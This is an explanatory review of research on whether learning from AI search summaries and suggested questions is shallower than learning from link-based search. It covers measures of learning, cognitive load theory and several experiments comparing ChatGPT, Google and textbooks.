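# Learning Unfamiliar Topics from AI Summaries and Suggested Questions: Evidence on Understanding, Trust and Source Checking

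## AI overviews, suggested questions and how learning from them is measured

An AI overview is a summary that a language model (software that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing) produces in answer to a search query. Search engines usually show it above the list of links, and sometimes in place of the list. Google calls its version AI Overviews. Overviews often come with suggested questions, which are follow-ups the user can click instead of writing their own, and topic expansion, which adds subtopics or related concepts to what the user asked about, as an outline, a list or a map.

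AI overviews and suggested questions each do some of the work that people used to do themselves when they looked into a subject. Liu, Hoeber and colleagues (2026) write in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)* that, until recently, researchers could assume that a search system helped people find sources, while people mostly evaluated and connected those sources themselves. Handing a mental task to an outside aid is called cognitive offloading. Much of the dispute about AI overviews is over which tasks a learner can hand over and still learn.

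### One learner, four tools

Ruth, an invented learner, has a broken gas boiler and an installer who recommends a heat pump. She has heard that it draws warmth from winter air, which sounds impossible to her. In rough outline, she needs to learn that a heat pump moves heat instead of making it. A fluid called a refrigerant, colder than the air outside, absorbs heat from that air and boils into a gas. A compressor squeezes the gas, which makes it much hotter. The hot gas releases its heat indoors and turns back into a liquid. A valve then lowers the liquid's pressure, which cools it so the cycle can repeat. The electricity mainly drives the compressor, so the house can receive several times more heat than a plain electric heater would produce from the same electricity.

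Link-based search gives Ruth a list of pages. She types "heat pump" and gets companies selling them. She tries again with "how does a heat pump work in winter", skips two results, and opens a government page and a video. The page mentions an "evaporator" and the video an "outdoor coil", and it takes her a minute to realise that these are the same part. The system finds and ranks the pages, but Ruth has to form the question, choose what to read, and combine and organise the information herself.

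In *The Search as Learning Spaceship*, von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues (2022) also invent a learner, a 14-year-old who wants to know how lightning forms. Her first click leads to storm footage with dramatic music, and she finds usable explanations only after adding the word "friction" to her query. Much of the effort of searching teaches nothing, because most web pages weren't made for teaching and search rankings reflect advertising, popularity or similarity to the query. But some of the effort does teach. Ruth, for example, had to match the evaporator to the outdoor coil herself, which gave her a small piece of understanding.

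An AI overview would have spared Ruth that. She would type her question once and read a paragraph that uses one name for each part. The system would select and combine the information as well as find it, but Ruth would still have to choose what to ask and fit the answer to what she knows.

Below the paragraph she sees a suggested question, "Are heat pumps less efficient in very cold weather?", and clicks it. The system has now supplied the question as well as the answer. The question may be better than one she would have thought of, but it may also have displaced her own, which was how freezing air can contain any heat at all. Google has been adding features of this sort. In May 2026 it announced an "explore new angles" section for the end of many AI responses, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026). Some overviews also turn terms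 in their text into links to new Google searches. Google's reason, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official*, is that people often ended up typing those terms in by hand. An empty box for follow-ups leaves the wording to the user. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, found such a box on some desktop overviews without the extra click it used to need.

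Last, Ruth asks for a topic map. It has "heat pump" in the middle and branches for the refrigerant cycle, air-source and ground-source models, running costs, noise and insulation. The system has taken over organising by dividing the subject into parts and arranging them in a hierarchy. Ruth learns that insulation is related to heat pumps, which she would not have known to ask about, but she has not had to work out why.

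Users can ask a chatbot for almost anything, so how much of the work of learning it does for them depends partly on their requests. In a talk that Liu and colleagues summarise, the information scientist Jaime Arguello described the prompts people wrote while using a system like ChatGPT to learn about diffusion and osmosis. They asked for definitions and examples, as they might have asked a search engine. Some asked for a multiple-choice test or checked a guess ("So osmosis is a type of diffusion?"). Others asked how the two concepts differ or what was important to know, and Arguello suspects that learners may need to work out these last two things for themselves.

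### How Google makes an overview, and how often one appears

A search-based overview draws on retrieved web pages as well as the model's memory. In its guide for website owners, Google says that its ordinary ranking systems first retrieve relevant pages from its index, and the model then uses those pages to write a response with links to supporting pages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Before retrieving, the model may also split the query into several related ones, which Google calls "query fan-out". For a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. So even a plain overview can expand the topic somewhat, without showing the reader the extra searches.

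Google's AI Mode uses the same technique in a separate tab, where the user can keep asking questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). It is still the smaller product, with 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). However, the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

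Overviews are far more common. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google on 7 and 8 December 2025, using software that imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey. Google showed an overview for 65.6% of all the queries and for 51.5% of the 5,000 that came from a collection of real users' queries. The 51.5% figure is the better guide to everyday searching, because the researchers chose the rest of the mix themselves.

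For learning, it matters more which queries produce an AI Overview. Product keywords from Amazon shoppers produced one 17.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for requests for an explanation taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for complicated things in simple terms. The same topics produced an overview 86.2% of the time when phrased as full questions and 76.5% when phrased as keywords. Google wrote in 2025 that AI Overviews "often don't trigger", which is fair for shopping but quite wrong for someone like Ruth, because people who ask Google to explain something unfamiliar will almost always see the summary first.

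Grossman and colleagues also compared the sources behind each overview with the ordinary first page of results for the same query. On average, 18% of the pages on either list appeared on both, which is about the overlap between two nine-page lists that share three pages. A low overlap does not show that either list is bad, since Google's ordinary results and Bing's overlapped even less in a smaller check of 100 queries. Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to draw on popular sites and on government and educational institutions, and more likely to draw on Google's own properties, including YouTube. They were not significantly more likely to use clearly bad sites, such as those with security threats.

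The gap in source popularity between ordinary search and overviews is widest at the top of the list. The first source was one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in overviews, while the difference across all sources was only 1.3 percentage points. The top sources matter because an overview shows only three until the reader clicks to see the rest. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources but did not assess whether the summaries were correct.

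The researchers' figures cover one company over two days. When they submitted the same query twice at the same moment, the two overviews shared about two thirds of their sources, compared with 78% for ordinary results. This is a problem for experiments on live overviews, because two participants who type identical words may be reading different summaries.

### Search as learning

Search as learning, the research field that treats searching as a way of acquiring knowledge, is older than any of these products. Urgo and Arguello (2025), in *Search as Learning*, trace it to a 2012 workshop on the future of information retrieval and to two seminars at Dagstuhl in Germany, in 2013 and 2017. Its founders thought link-based search served people looking up a fact but neglected people trying to understand something. This criticism matters when an experiment uses link-based search as the standard of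 comparison.

Much of the field starts from constructivism, the theory that people learn by fitting new information into what they already know, not just by taking it in. When the new information doesn't fit, they revise what they know. The field's idea of good help, called scaffolding, also comes from this theory. In scaffolding, a teacher supports learners but leaves them to work things out, and removes the support as they improve.

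Researchers in the field mostly describe how well someone has learned using Bloom's levels, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1956 and Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl later revised. The six levels run from simple to complex. Ruth can *remember* that a heat pump has a compressor, *understand* the cycle well enough to explain it in her own words, and *apply* it to predict what happens on a colder night. She would *analyse* by comparing a heat pump with, say, an electric heater, *evaluate* by judging whether a heat pump would suit her draughty house, and *create* by drawing up a heating plan. Depth of learning, meaning how far a person can go beyond recognising facts to explain, connect and apply what they learned, corresponds roughly to the levels above the first.

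### What each measure can miss

In *Learning assessments in search-as-learning*, Urgo and Arguello (2022) counted nine kinds of assessment in the field's studies. Which kind researchers choose can determine an experiment's results.

The easiest way to measure learning is to ask people how much they learned. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a recent study of academic search, includes such ratings before and after each session, alongside a second measure. These ratings reflect how much people feel they learned, which tracks test scores in some studies but not in others. People who know little also tend to overrate themselves, and searching can make this worse. Von Hoyer and colleagues cite evidence that people grew more confident in wrong answers after a short search.

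Many experiments have participants write an essay or summary afterwards. This lets participants show everything they learned, and graders can look for connections and judgements as well as facts. But it also favours good writers, and some participants will write less than they know. A grader who only counts arguments for and against is testing memory. If participants can still see the AI overview while they write, their essays may reflect the quality of the overview and show very little of what they learned.

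Tests taken right after the session are easier to mark. Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, and like short-answer questions, they cover only what the examiner thought to ask. Many of these questions test only the lower levels of learning. Urgo and Arguello recommend building the search task around a test that subject experts have already validated. Their example is an 18-item test on osmosis and diffusion that pairs each "what" question with a "why" question, so researchers can give credit only when both answers are right.

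Any test score also depends on what people knew beforehand. One correction is the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

If Ruth goes from 4 to 7 out of 10, her normalised gain is 3/6, or 0.5. A plumber who goes from 8 to 9 also gets 0.5.

Retention is what a learner still knows after a delay, tested without the tool. Urgo and Arguello advise waiting at least 24 hours before testing, because people lose the most new material within the first 18 to 24 hours. In a 2024 experiment of theirs, people who set themselves goals before searching did no better than others immediately afterwards, but had retained more a week later. Delayed tests also have weaknesses, because some participants never come back and others may have read about the subject in the meantime.

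A transfer task asks people to use what they learned on a problem that was not in the material. For example, Ruth might have to explain why the back of a refrigerator is warm. Success is strong evidence of understanding, but failure is harder to interpret because people often do not notice that something they know applies to a new problem. These tasks are hard to write, and search-as-learning studies have seldom used them.

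Finally, a learner can draw a concept map, with ideas as points and the relations between them as lines. Researchers have used mind maps, which are similar, mainly to track how a person's picture of a subject changes during a search. A map shows structure well but gives little evidence of whether the person could evaluate or create anything. People new to the format may also draw poor maps of things they understand.

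### Comparing one tool with another

An experiment needs a fair comparison as well as a good measure. Random assignment means that chance decides who uses which tool, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. In a between-subjects design, where each person uses one tool, one group may still happen to know more about heat pumps at the outset, so it is a good idea to test participants' knowledge beforehand.

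In a within-subjects design, each person uses every tool, so differences between groups of people can't explain the results, though practice with the first tool may affect how people use the second. Liu and colleagues describe a within-subjects study by Kevin Schott that compared a social-science search engine with and without a summary of the top five results. Participants clicked and reworded their queries slightly less with the summary, and the overall effects were mixed.

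To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers report a standardised effect size. This is usually the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. With an effect of 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group, if the scores follow a bell curve.

Researchers interpret the experiments on AI overviews in three ways. Some hold that a summary makes learning shallower, because selecting and combining sources is a large part of how people understand a subject. Others hold that a clear summary gives newcomers a sound start, since they cannot yet tell good pages from poor ones and would otherwise spend their effort on searching rather than on the subject. A third group holds that the effect depends on what the learner still has to do after reading. In their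 view, the same overview can help someone who must then explain or question it and harm someone who only reads it.

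## The view that ready-made summaries make learning shallower

People who hold this view think learners mostly understand what they have to find, compare and combine for themselves, so a finished summary removes the work that would have taught them. The argument applies to accurate summaries too. Even if every sentence in Ruth's paragraph about heat pumps is true, she might learn less from it than from a government page and a video that use different names for the same part.

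Ruth could probably repeat that a compressor squeezes the refrigerant, but she might struggle to explain why the refrigerant has to be colder than the winter air, because she never had to work out how the parts depend on each other. Jin Ho Yun, a marketing professor who co-wrote the largest set of experiments on the question, makes the same argument in New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025). He says traditional search "forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", whereas a language model replaces that effort with a single summary.

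A broader version of the view, in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, starts from the idea that reasoning improves with practice and gets worse without it. Calculators may have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but they follow exact rules that anyone can look up, and they free up time for harder thinking. Language models take over some of that harder thinking, and their errors can look plausible. This claim is about habits formed over years of use, so a single-session experiment cannot test it.

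### Why effort might help people learn

The view rests on a 1972 proposal by the psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart that memory depends on how deeply a person processes something. Thinking about what a word means and how it relates to other things leaves a stronger memory than noticing how it sounds. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* applies this idea to AI-generated material, which already contains the explanations and connections, so students receive an analysis without having analysed anything. That is plausible, but a person can also think hard about a paragraph someone else wrote. The theory predicts poor memory after shallow reading, but only experiments can show whether summaries cause people to read that way.

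People remember something better if they produced it than if they read it, which is known as the generation effect. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf demonstrated this in 1978 with pairs of words. Some participants read a pair such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply the synonym themselves. Those who supplied the word remembered it better. When Sharon Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies in 2007, the average advantage was 0.40 standard deviations, which would put the average person who generated the answer ahead of about 66% of those who read it.

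Searching the web is very different from completing a word. When Ruth searched, she read the facts about heat pumps on other people's pages, but she made the connection between the evaporator and the outdoor coil herself. Citing the generation effect against AI overviews therefore assumes that the effect extends from single words to connections between ideas.

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the related term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow people down while they study but help them remember or use the material later. Examples include spreading study over several days and recalling a text from memory instead of rereading it. In a 2006 study by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either read it again or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more of it, 81% against 75%. A week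 later, the students who had practised recalling the passage remembered 56% of it, compared with 42% for the rereaders.

Because of that reversal, experiments that only test people immediately can make the easier method look better. Bjork also thought that many difficulties are undesirable. A difficulty helps when the learner can overcome it and has to think about the material to do so. Comparing two explanations of the refrigerant cycle might qualify, but scrolling past companies that sell heat pumps does not. Link-based search involves a good deal of both, so we can't conclude from the older research whether people learn more from searching than from reading a summary.

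### An early experiment with ChatGPT

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, compared Google with ChatGPT. In April and May 2023, they gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes to research whether mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk. They randomly assigned 47 students to use Google and 44 to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Afterwards, the students wrote advice to a fictitious friend who wanted good sun protection but worried about the particles. They could not look back at web pages or chats while they wrote.

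Before writing, the students filled in a questionnaire about mental load, with ratings from 1 to 7. Cognitive load theory, which starts from the small capacity of working memory, divides this load into three kinds:

- Extraneous load comes from the way material reaches the learner, for example among irrelevant pages. It averaged 3.96 with Google and 3.00 with ChatGPT.
- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material itself, and averaged 4.43 and 3.16.
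- Germane load is the effort of connecting ideas and building an understanding of them. It averaged 4.79 and 3.14.

ChatGPT made the task easier in every respect, but the largest drop was in germane load, the kind that theorists consider useful.

Stadler and colleagues had not predicted which group would write better advice. Research on how students manage their own learning suggested that an easier search would help them understand the content. Cognitive load theory suggested the opposite, because students who draw fewer inferences should remember less. The Google group's advice covered an average of 1.87 of seven relevant points, and the ChatGPT group's covered 1.20. Those averages imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the average Google user did better than roughly 76% of the ChatGPT users. With only 91 students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1 standard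 deviations.

This measure counts the relevant points in each student's justification, which mostly tests memory. Students got credit for mentioning, for example, that people could inhale particles from a spray or that a coating could make the particles safer, and nobody mentioned more than four such points. Stadler and colleagues call the measure the quality of the justifications and conclude that the ChatGPT group reasoned less well. The result is good evidence that the ChatGPT users put fewer relevant points into their advice, but much weaker evidence about their reasoning.

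Germane load may explain the gap, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers divided the difference between the groups into a part that operated through germane load and a part that did not. Only the first part was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result that large, so they concluded that germane load accounted for the whole effect. However, the other part was slightly larger (0.19 against 0.15 in standardised units), and a study of 91 people is too small to rule it out. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of useful effort, because a student who was merely confused might agree with one of its statements about germane load, that it is "difficult to connect the central content with each other".

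ChatGPT also did not push the students towards one answer, although the researchers had expected it to. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of the 47 Google users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another, simpler explanation for the gap in the advice is that GPT-3.5 may have mentioned fewer of the seven points than the web pages did, since the researchers did not control what the students read. If so, the ChatGPT group had less information, and the experiment shows little about the value of combining sources. A researcher would have to give both groups the same facts to separate the two explanations.

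### Melumad and Yun's seven experiments

Yun and his co-author Shiri Melumad did this in one of seven experiments published in PNAS Nexus in October 2025. The experiments had 10,462 participants in all, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun predicted that people who learned from summaries would risk shallower knowledge "even when the core facts in the results are the same". New Mexico State University describes all seven as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

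The researchers first compared the two tools by letting people use them freely. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they recruited 1,104 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and asked them to imagine that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group learned about the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice. This resembles ordinary use, but it has the same weakness as the sunscreen experiment, because ChatGPT and Google may have given people different information.

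For the same-facts experiment, Melumad and Yun recruited 1,979 people and kept the gardening task, but let each person type only one query. The results were prepared in advance and didn't depend on the query. Some people got a set of linked websites, and others got a ChatGPT-style summary containing the same information. People who got the summary still felt that they had learned less. Of the seven experiments, this one is the most important for the view that summaries make learning shallower, because the difference can't be explained by facts missing from the summary.

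Still, a set of websites differs from a summary in several ways. The reader has to open pages, reads several writers' explanations and may see the same fact more than once. Any of these could help, and repetition could help even if the reader didn't combine anything. Both groups also had access to the same facts, but they may not have read the same ones. So the experiment shows that the format matters, but not that combining sources is the reason.

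The next experiment most closely resembles what people now see when they search. Participants prepared advice on leading a healthier life, using either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overviews. Melumad and Yun used Google for both groups in case people approach ChatGPT and Google differently, and they again found shallower knowledge among those who used the summaries. The two groups may not have seen the same information, though, because Grossman and colleagues found that an overview and the ordinary results for the same query mostly draw on different pages. The same-facts experiment controls for this better and the AI Overviews experiment is more realistic, so the two are more convincing together than either alone.

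According to Hedrih, people who used summaries in these experiments spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They then put less thought and time into their advice and felt it was less their own. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person. Yun adds that it referred to fewer concrete facts.

The similarity of the texts doesn't contradict Stadler and colleagues, who found no narrowing of opinion. They recorded whether students recommended the sunscreen, opposed it or stayed neutral, while Melumad and Yun compared what people wrote. People who use much the same words can still reach different verdicts, and those who agree on a verdict may have different reasons for it.

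Hedrih reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and large experiments can detect very small effects. If Melumad and Yun divided their 1,104 gardeners evenly, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations would have been statistically significant, and with 1,979 people, a gap of about 0.09 would be enough. A learner would hardly notice a difference that small. The pattern's consistency across several designs is good evidence that it is real, but Ruth cannot tell from it how much she would lose by reading the overview.

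### What happened when ChatGPT showed its sources

In an experiment with roughly 800 people, Melumad and Yun tested whether adding links to summaries would help, using a version of ChatGPT that linked to its original sources. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, only about one in four people clicked any link, and the results were otherwise the same as before. Writing in ScienceAlert, Melumad concludes that once people had a summary, the links did not motivate them to dig deeper.

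About three quarters of the participants opened none of the sources, which limits what the experiment can show about the sources' effect on learning. Those who did click chose to, so they were probably more curious or more careful to begin with, and comparing them with the rest would not be a fair test. A person who reads a summary and then opens three of its sources might learn as much as someone who starts from links, but to find out, researchers would have to assign people to open the sources. The participants were also paid volunteers whom the researchers had asked to learn something, so field data are a better guide to how often people click in everyday searches.

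Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research for Science News Explores, thinks that following the links or checking the facts would bring back some of the benefits of web search. He reads the experiments as showing that language models reduce people's motivation to think for themselves, and that people don't naturally use the tools as well as they could. Melumad, who also isn't calling for people to give up AI, plans to study "healthy frictions", features that make an AI tool slightly harder to use and are meant to get people to learn more actively.

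### Did readers find the advice worse?

The results so far are based on how participants felt or on features of their writing that a computer can count, such as length. But a text might be short because its writer judged well what to include. Melumad and Yun therefore had 1,501 other people rate the advice about healthy living from the AI Overviews experiment, without telling them how its writers had learned about the subject. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the raters found the advice written after AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

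This answers the suspicion that the summary group was just more concise. The raters did not know which tool the writers had used, so prejudice against AI can't explain their ratings. But they were ordinary readers judging how the advice came across. A longer, more detailed text can seem more trustworthy even if the details are wrong, and nobody in the experiment followed the advice to see whether it worked.

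### From less effort to thinner advice

Melumad and Yun explain their results as a chain of causes. A summary spares people the effort of finding and combining information, so their knowledge is shallower. This leads them to put less effort into giving advice, which makes the advice sparser and less original, and so less persuasive to readers. The researchers manipulated only the first step in this chain, by deciding who got a summary and who got links.

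| Step in the proposed chain | Evidence | Manipulated or measured |
|---|---|---|
| People get a summary instead of links | The researchers assigned the tool or format | Manipulated |
| They put in less effort | Time spent learning | Measured |
| Their knowledge is shallower | Their own reports of how much they learned | Measured |
| They invest less in the advice | Reported thought and ownership, time spent writing | Measured |
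| The advice is sparser and less original | Length, facts mentioned, similarity to other people's advice | Measured |
| Readers value it less | Ratings from 1,501 people who did not know the writer's tool | Measured |

Random assignment justifies the claim that summaries caused the differences in each measured row, but not the claim that each step caused the next. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour learn the same amount about heat pumps, Ruth from an overview and her neighbour from five web pages. The neighbour has spent half an hour on the subject, feels like something of an expert and writes a full page of advice. Ruth feels she has only passed on what Google told her, so she writes four lines. Her advice is sparser because she feels less ownership of the subject, even though she knows as much as her neighbour.

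Researchers could separate these possibilities by having both groups write for the same length of time, or by testing what people know instead of asking them to write advice. If the difference disappeared when writing time was equal, that would suggest that summaries mainly affect how hard people try afterwards. If the groups still differed on a test of knowledge, that would strengthen the case that summaries make learning shallower.

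### The main objections

The most serious objection to this view is the lack of a direct test of what people learned. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the evidence of shallower knowledge comes from what people said about their own learning and, less directly, from the advice they wrote. New Mexico State University says that participants who used summaries "retained less", but it does not describe any test of retention. According to infoDOCKET, the researchers suggest that language models may be less useful than web search for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. That also goes further than the evidence, because no one had to apply what they learned by planting a garden.

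Melumad and Yun's participants felt that they had learned less from the smooth summaries, which is surprising because research on desirable difficulties has repeatedly found that people mistake ease for learning. They may have judged themselves correctly, or they may have used effort as a clue and assumed that ten minutes of clicking must have taught them more than one minute of reading. Yun says that the way people encounter information shapes their sense of what they know. If he is right, participants' ratings could differ between the formats even when their knowledge does not.

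Some results on accuracy count against this view. Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) found that students answered more accurately, on average, after using a language model than after searching, and they contrast this with Melumad and Yun's findings. Both results could hold if summaries help people get facts right but leave them with less to say about how the facts connect. The view would then be narrower than headlines about shallow learning suggest. Older memory research also gives reason to wait for tests given after a delay, as in an eight-day experiment with ChatGPT and Google.

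A weaker but reasonable objection, raised by Hedrih, is that participants received the same money however good their advice was, so many probably wanted to finish quickly. This applied to both groups, so it can't have produced the difference by itself. It could have made the difference larger, because an uninterested person can stop after a minute with a summary but has to open something when given a list of links. Melumad and Yun partly dealt with this in later experiments by using topics that mattered personally to the participants, and the results held. A bonus for good advice would have been a more direct check. However, people who want to finish quickly may be a fairly realistic sample of casual browsers.

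The familiarity of the topics matters more for someone in Ruth's position. Most adults already know something about healthy living, and many know something about growing vegetables, which helps them choose among a list of links. Experiments on everyday topics could therefore overstate how well link-based search works for a beginner.

This objection applies less to the sunscreen experiment, because Stadler and colleagues excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might already have known about the subject. The remaining students averaged 2.96 out of 8 on a multiple-choice test of nanotechnology, when guessing alone would give about 2. They were nearly beginners, and the Google group still wrote more wide-ranging advice. But they were university students, who tend to read well and have years of practice searching the web. A beginner without those skills might get much less from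 a list of links.

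## The view that AI summaries give newcomers a sound start

People who hold this view think link-based search is hardest for those who know least about a subject. To search well, Ruth needs words such as "refrigerant", which she would normally learn from the pages she is trying to find. Once she finds some pages, she can't yet tell whether defrosting is central to how a heat pump works or a detail for installers. With an AI summary, she can ask in her own words, and an accurate one gives her the main parts, their names and how they fit together. She can then concentrate on understanding the subject, and she knows what to search for if she wants to read more.

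Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation*, recommend that learners, especially those with no background in a subject, start with a language model to get the key concepts and then move on to books to deepen and retain what they have learned. One student in their experiment liked starting with ChatGPT because "it provided answers even to abstract questions".

Yang and colleagues asked 75 educators, mainly school teachers, professors and teaching assistants, which source would work best for a student teaching herself an unfamiliar course. Only 12% chose ChatGPT, while 52% chose books and 36% chose Google. The educators were fairly comfortable with automating the collection of material, but wanted students to form the questions, choose the sources and organise the information themselves. Two argued that students should know enough to notice errors and biases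 before they use automated tools. That worry is reasonable, but a beginner who can't spot a mistake in an AI summary can't easily spot one on a web page either. Reading several pages can help, because they may contradict each other and so alert the reader to a problem.

### Cognitive load theory

The argument about attention comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. The load ratings in the sunscreen experiment are based on the same theory. Working memory, where people hold whatever they are thinking about, has room for only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Long-term memory has no such practical limit, and it stores related items in groups that a person can think about as one thing. A heating engineer thinks of the refrigerant cycle as a single idea, but Ruth has to keep the refrigerant, the compressor, the valve and several temperatures in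 mind separately. By the time she gets to the valve, she may have lost track of the temperatures.

In its best-known form, the theory treats the three kinds of load as a sum that has to fit within working memory:

intrinsic load + extraneous load + germane load ≤ working memory capacity

Intrinsic load depends on what a person already knows as well as on the material, so the refrigerant cycle has a high intrinsic load for Ruth and almost none for the engineer. When intrinsic load is high, extraneous load, such as remembering which of six tabs had the diagram, can take up the room she needs for connecting the parts. The engineer could cope with a badly organised website that would defeat Ruth. (Sweller later stopped counting germane load as a separate quantity and treated it as the working memory that people devote to intrinsic load, but the advice to cut extraneous load is the same.)

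Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from worked examples. In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students who studied solved problems later solved similar ones faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving problems. This looks like the opposite of the generation effect. But later research found that the benefit of worked examples fades as students learn more and can even reverse, because explanations that beginners need are extra reading for people who already understand. If AI overviews work like worked examples, which is an assumption, they should help Ruth more than the engineer, and help her less as she learns.

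Ruth took a minute to realise that the evaporator and the outdoor coil were the same part. People who think summaries make learning shallower would call that a desirable difficulty. A cognitive load theorist would probably call it extraneous load, because the pages happened to use different names for the part, which has nothing to do with how a heat pump works. The theory can't settle this by itself, because researchers often classify an effort only after seeing whether people learned from it.

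Cutting extraneous load also allows people to think harder about the material but doesn't ensure that they will. In the sunscreen experiment, germane load fell along with extraneous load, so the ChatGPT users seem to have had spare attention that they didn't use.

### Books, Google and ChatGPT on three topics

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment that supports this view. Their 92 students, from a South Korean university, studied three topics on three consecutive days: the solar system, statistical sampling and database systems. Each student used Google for one topic, ChatGPT running GPT-4o for another, and PDF textbooks for the third, with keyword search turned off to imitate printed books. The researchers paired topics and tools at random and excluded anyone who answered all three questions correctly on a short test of prior knowledge.

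The students had 40 minutes to work towards three set goals, such as explaining how probability sampling differs from non-probability sampling. They wrote down their own questions, looked for answers and recorded what they found. After five minutes with their notes, they spent 20 minutes drawing a concept map by hand and then took a nine-question multiple-choice test. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions in a different order. The top tenth earned a bonus, which gave the students more reason to learn than Melumad and Yun's participants had.

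Students drew larger maps after using ChatGPT than after reading books. Their maps had an average of 23.76 concepts, compared with 18.67 (a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations), and 32.83 connections, compared with 25.69 (about 0.4 standard deviations). Both sets of maps had about 1.4 connections per concept, so students included more ideas after using ChatGPT but did not link them more densely. The maps did not differ significantly in depth (the number of levels from general to specific), except that ChatGPT users drew deeper maps of databases.

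Yang and colleagues judged whether the maps were right by merging all the students' maps and measuring how far each one agreed with the group. They found no significant difference in agreement between the tools. This offers some reassurance that ChatGPT users hadn't just added junk, but agreement is a weak check on accuracy because a mistake shared by many students would raise their scores.

On the immediate test, students scored significantly lower after using books than after using ChatGPT or Google. The gap appeared for the solar system and databases but not for sampling. Two weeks later, scores for books and Google no longer differed significantly. ChatGPT's lead over books had shrunk and was significant only when the researchers averaged the three topics.

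In the 2024 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that books were better for retention. They reasoned that the gap had narrowed because students forgot less of what they had read in books. But suppose students' scores fell from 7 to 5.5 after using ChatGPT and from 5 to 4.5 after using books (these numbers are invented). They would have forgotten less of what they learned from books but would still know more of what they learned from ChatGPT. Scores also tend to converge as people forget, since they can't fall much below the level of guessing. The abstract of the December 2025 revision reports no long-term inferiority for ChatGPT, which describes these results better.

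For Ruth, the comparison between ChatGPT and Google is more useful, because few people with a broken boiler would open a textbook. Yang and colleagues report significant differences only between books and another tool. Their experiment is good evidence that a beginner with 40 minutes learns more from ChatGPT than from a textbook without a search function, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is better than a search engine.

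The students also did far more than read summaries, since they wrote questions, notes and a map before taking the test. They clicked, highlighted and typed more with ChatGPT than with the other tools, and completed at least about as many notes. Yang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that ChatGPT made them passive, though they acknowledge that clicking and typing are not the same as thinking. Students with higher grades did better on the tests whichever tool they used. In recordings of 15 students using ChatGPT, the eight with high grades read closely and returned to earlier answers, while the seven with low grades skimmed and copied more.

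### Less effort and similar memory

If a chatbot frees up people's attention and they use that attention well, they should remember at least as much with less effort. Researchers based mainly at Université Laval in Quebec tested this with Phi-3, a small language model Microsoft released in 2024.

In *Chatbot Memory* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2025), 60 adults answered 12 questions on subjects such as the threats to sea turtles, writing 75 to 100 words for each. Half used a chatbot and could check its answers on the web, while the other half browsed the web without AI. Both groups rated their prior knowledge at about 2.3 out of 10, so they were close to beginners. Everyone then took a surprise memory test.

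The chatbot group found the work less mentally demanding, rating it 4.3 out of 10 compared with 5.5 for the web group. They got 45.7% of the memory questions right, compared with 49.0% for the web group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 59 people in the analysis, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points in favour of the web group to 8 in favour of the chatbot group, which is too wide a range to support Marois and colleagues' claim that the groups' memory was equivalent.

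Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, used nearly the same procedure, analysed data from 56 people and kept Google's AI Overviews out of the web group's search results. The chatbot group again reported less mental demand. They got 43.3% of the memory questions right, compared with 50.6% for the web group, but this wider gap was still not statistically significant. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 2.4 times as likely if the choice of tool made no difference as if it did. By convention that is weak evidence, and the researchers caution against treating it as strong evidence that the two tools are equally good.

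The two papers may also overlap. The later one describes its participants as a different set, but it says that part of the work had appeared in 2025, and both studies started with 33 men and 27 women. It is safer to treat them as one result than as an experiment and a successful replication.

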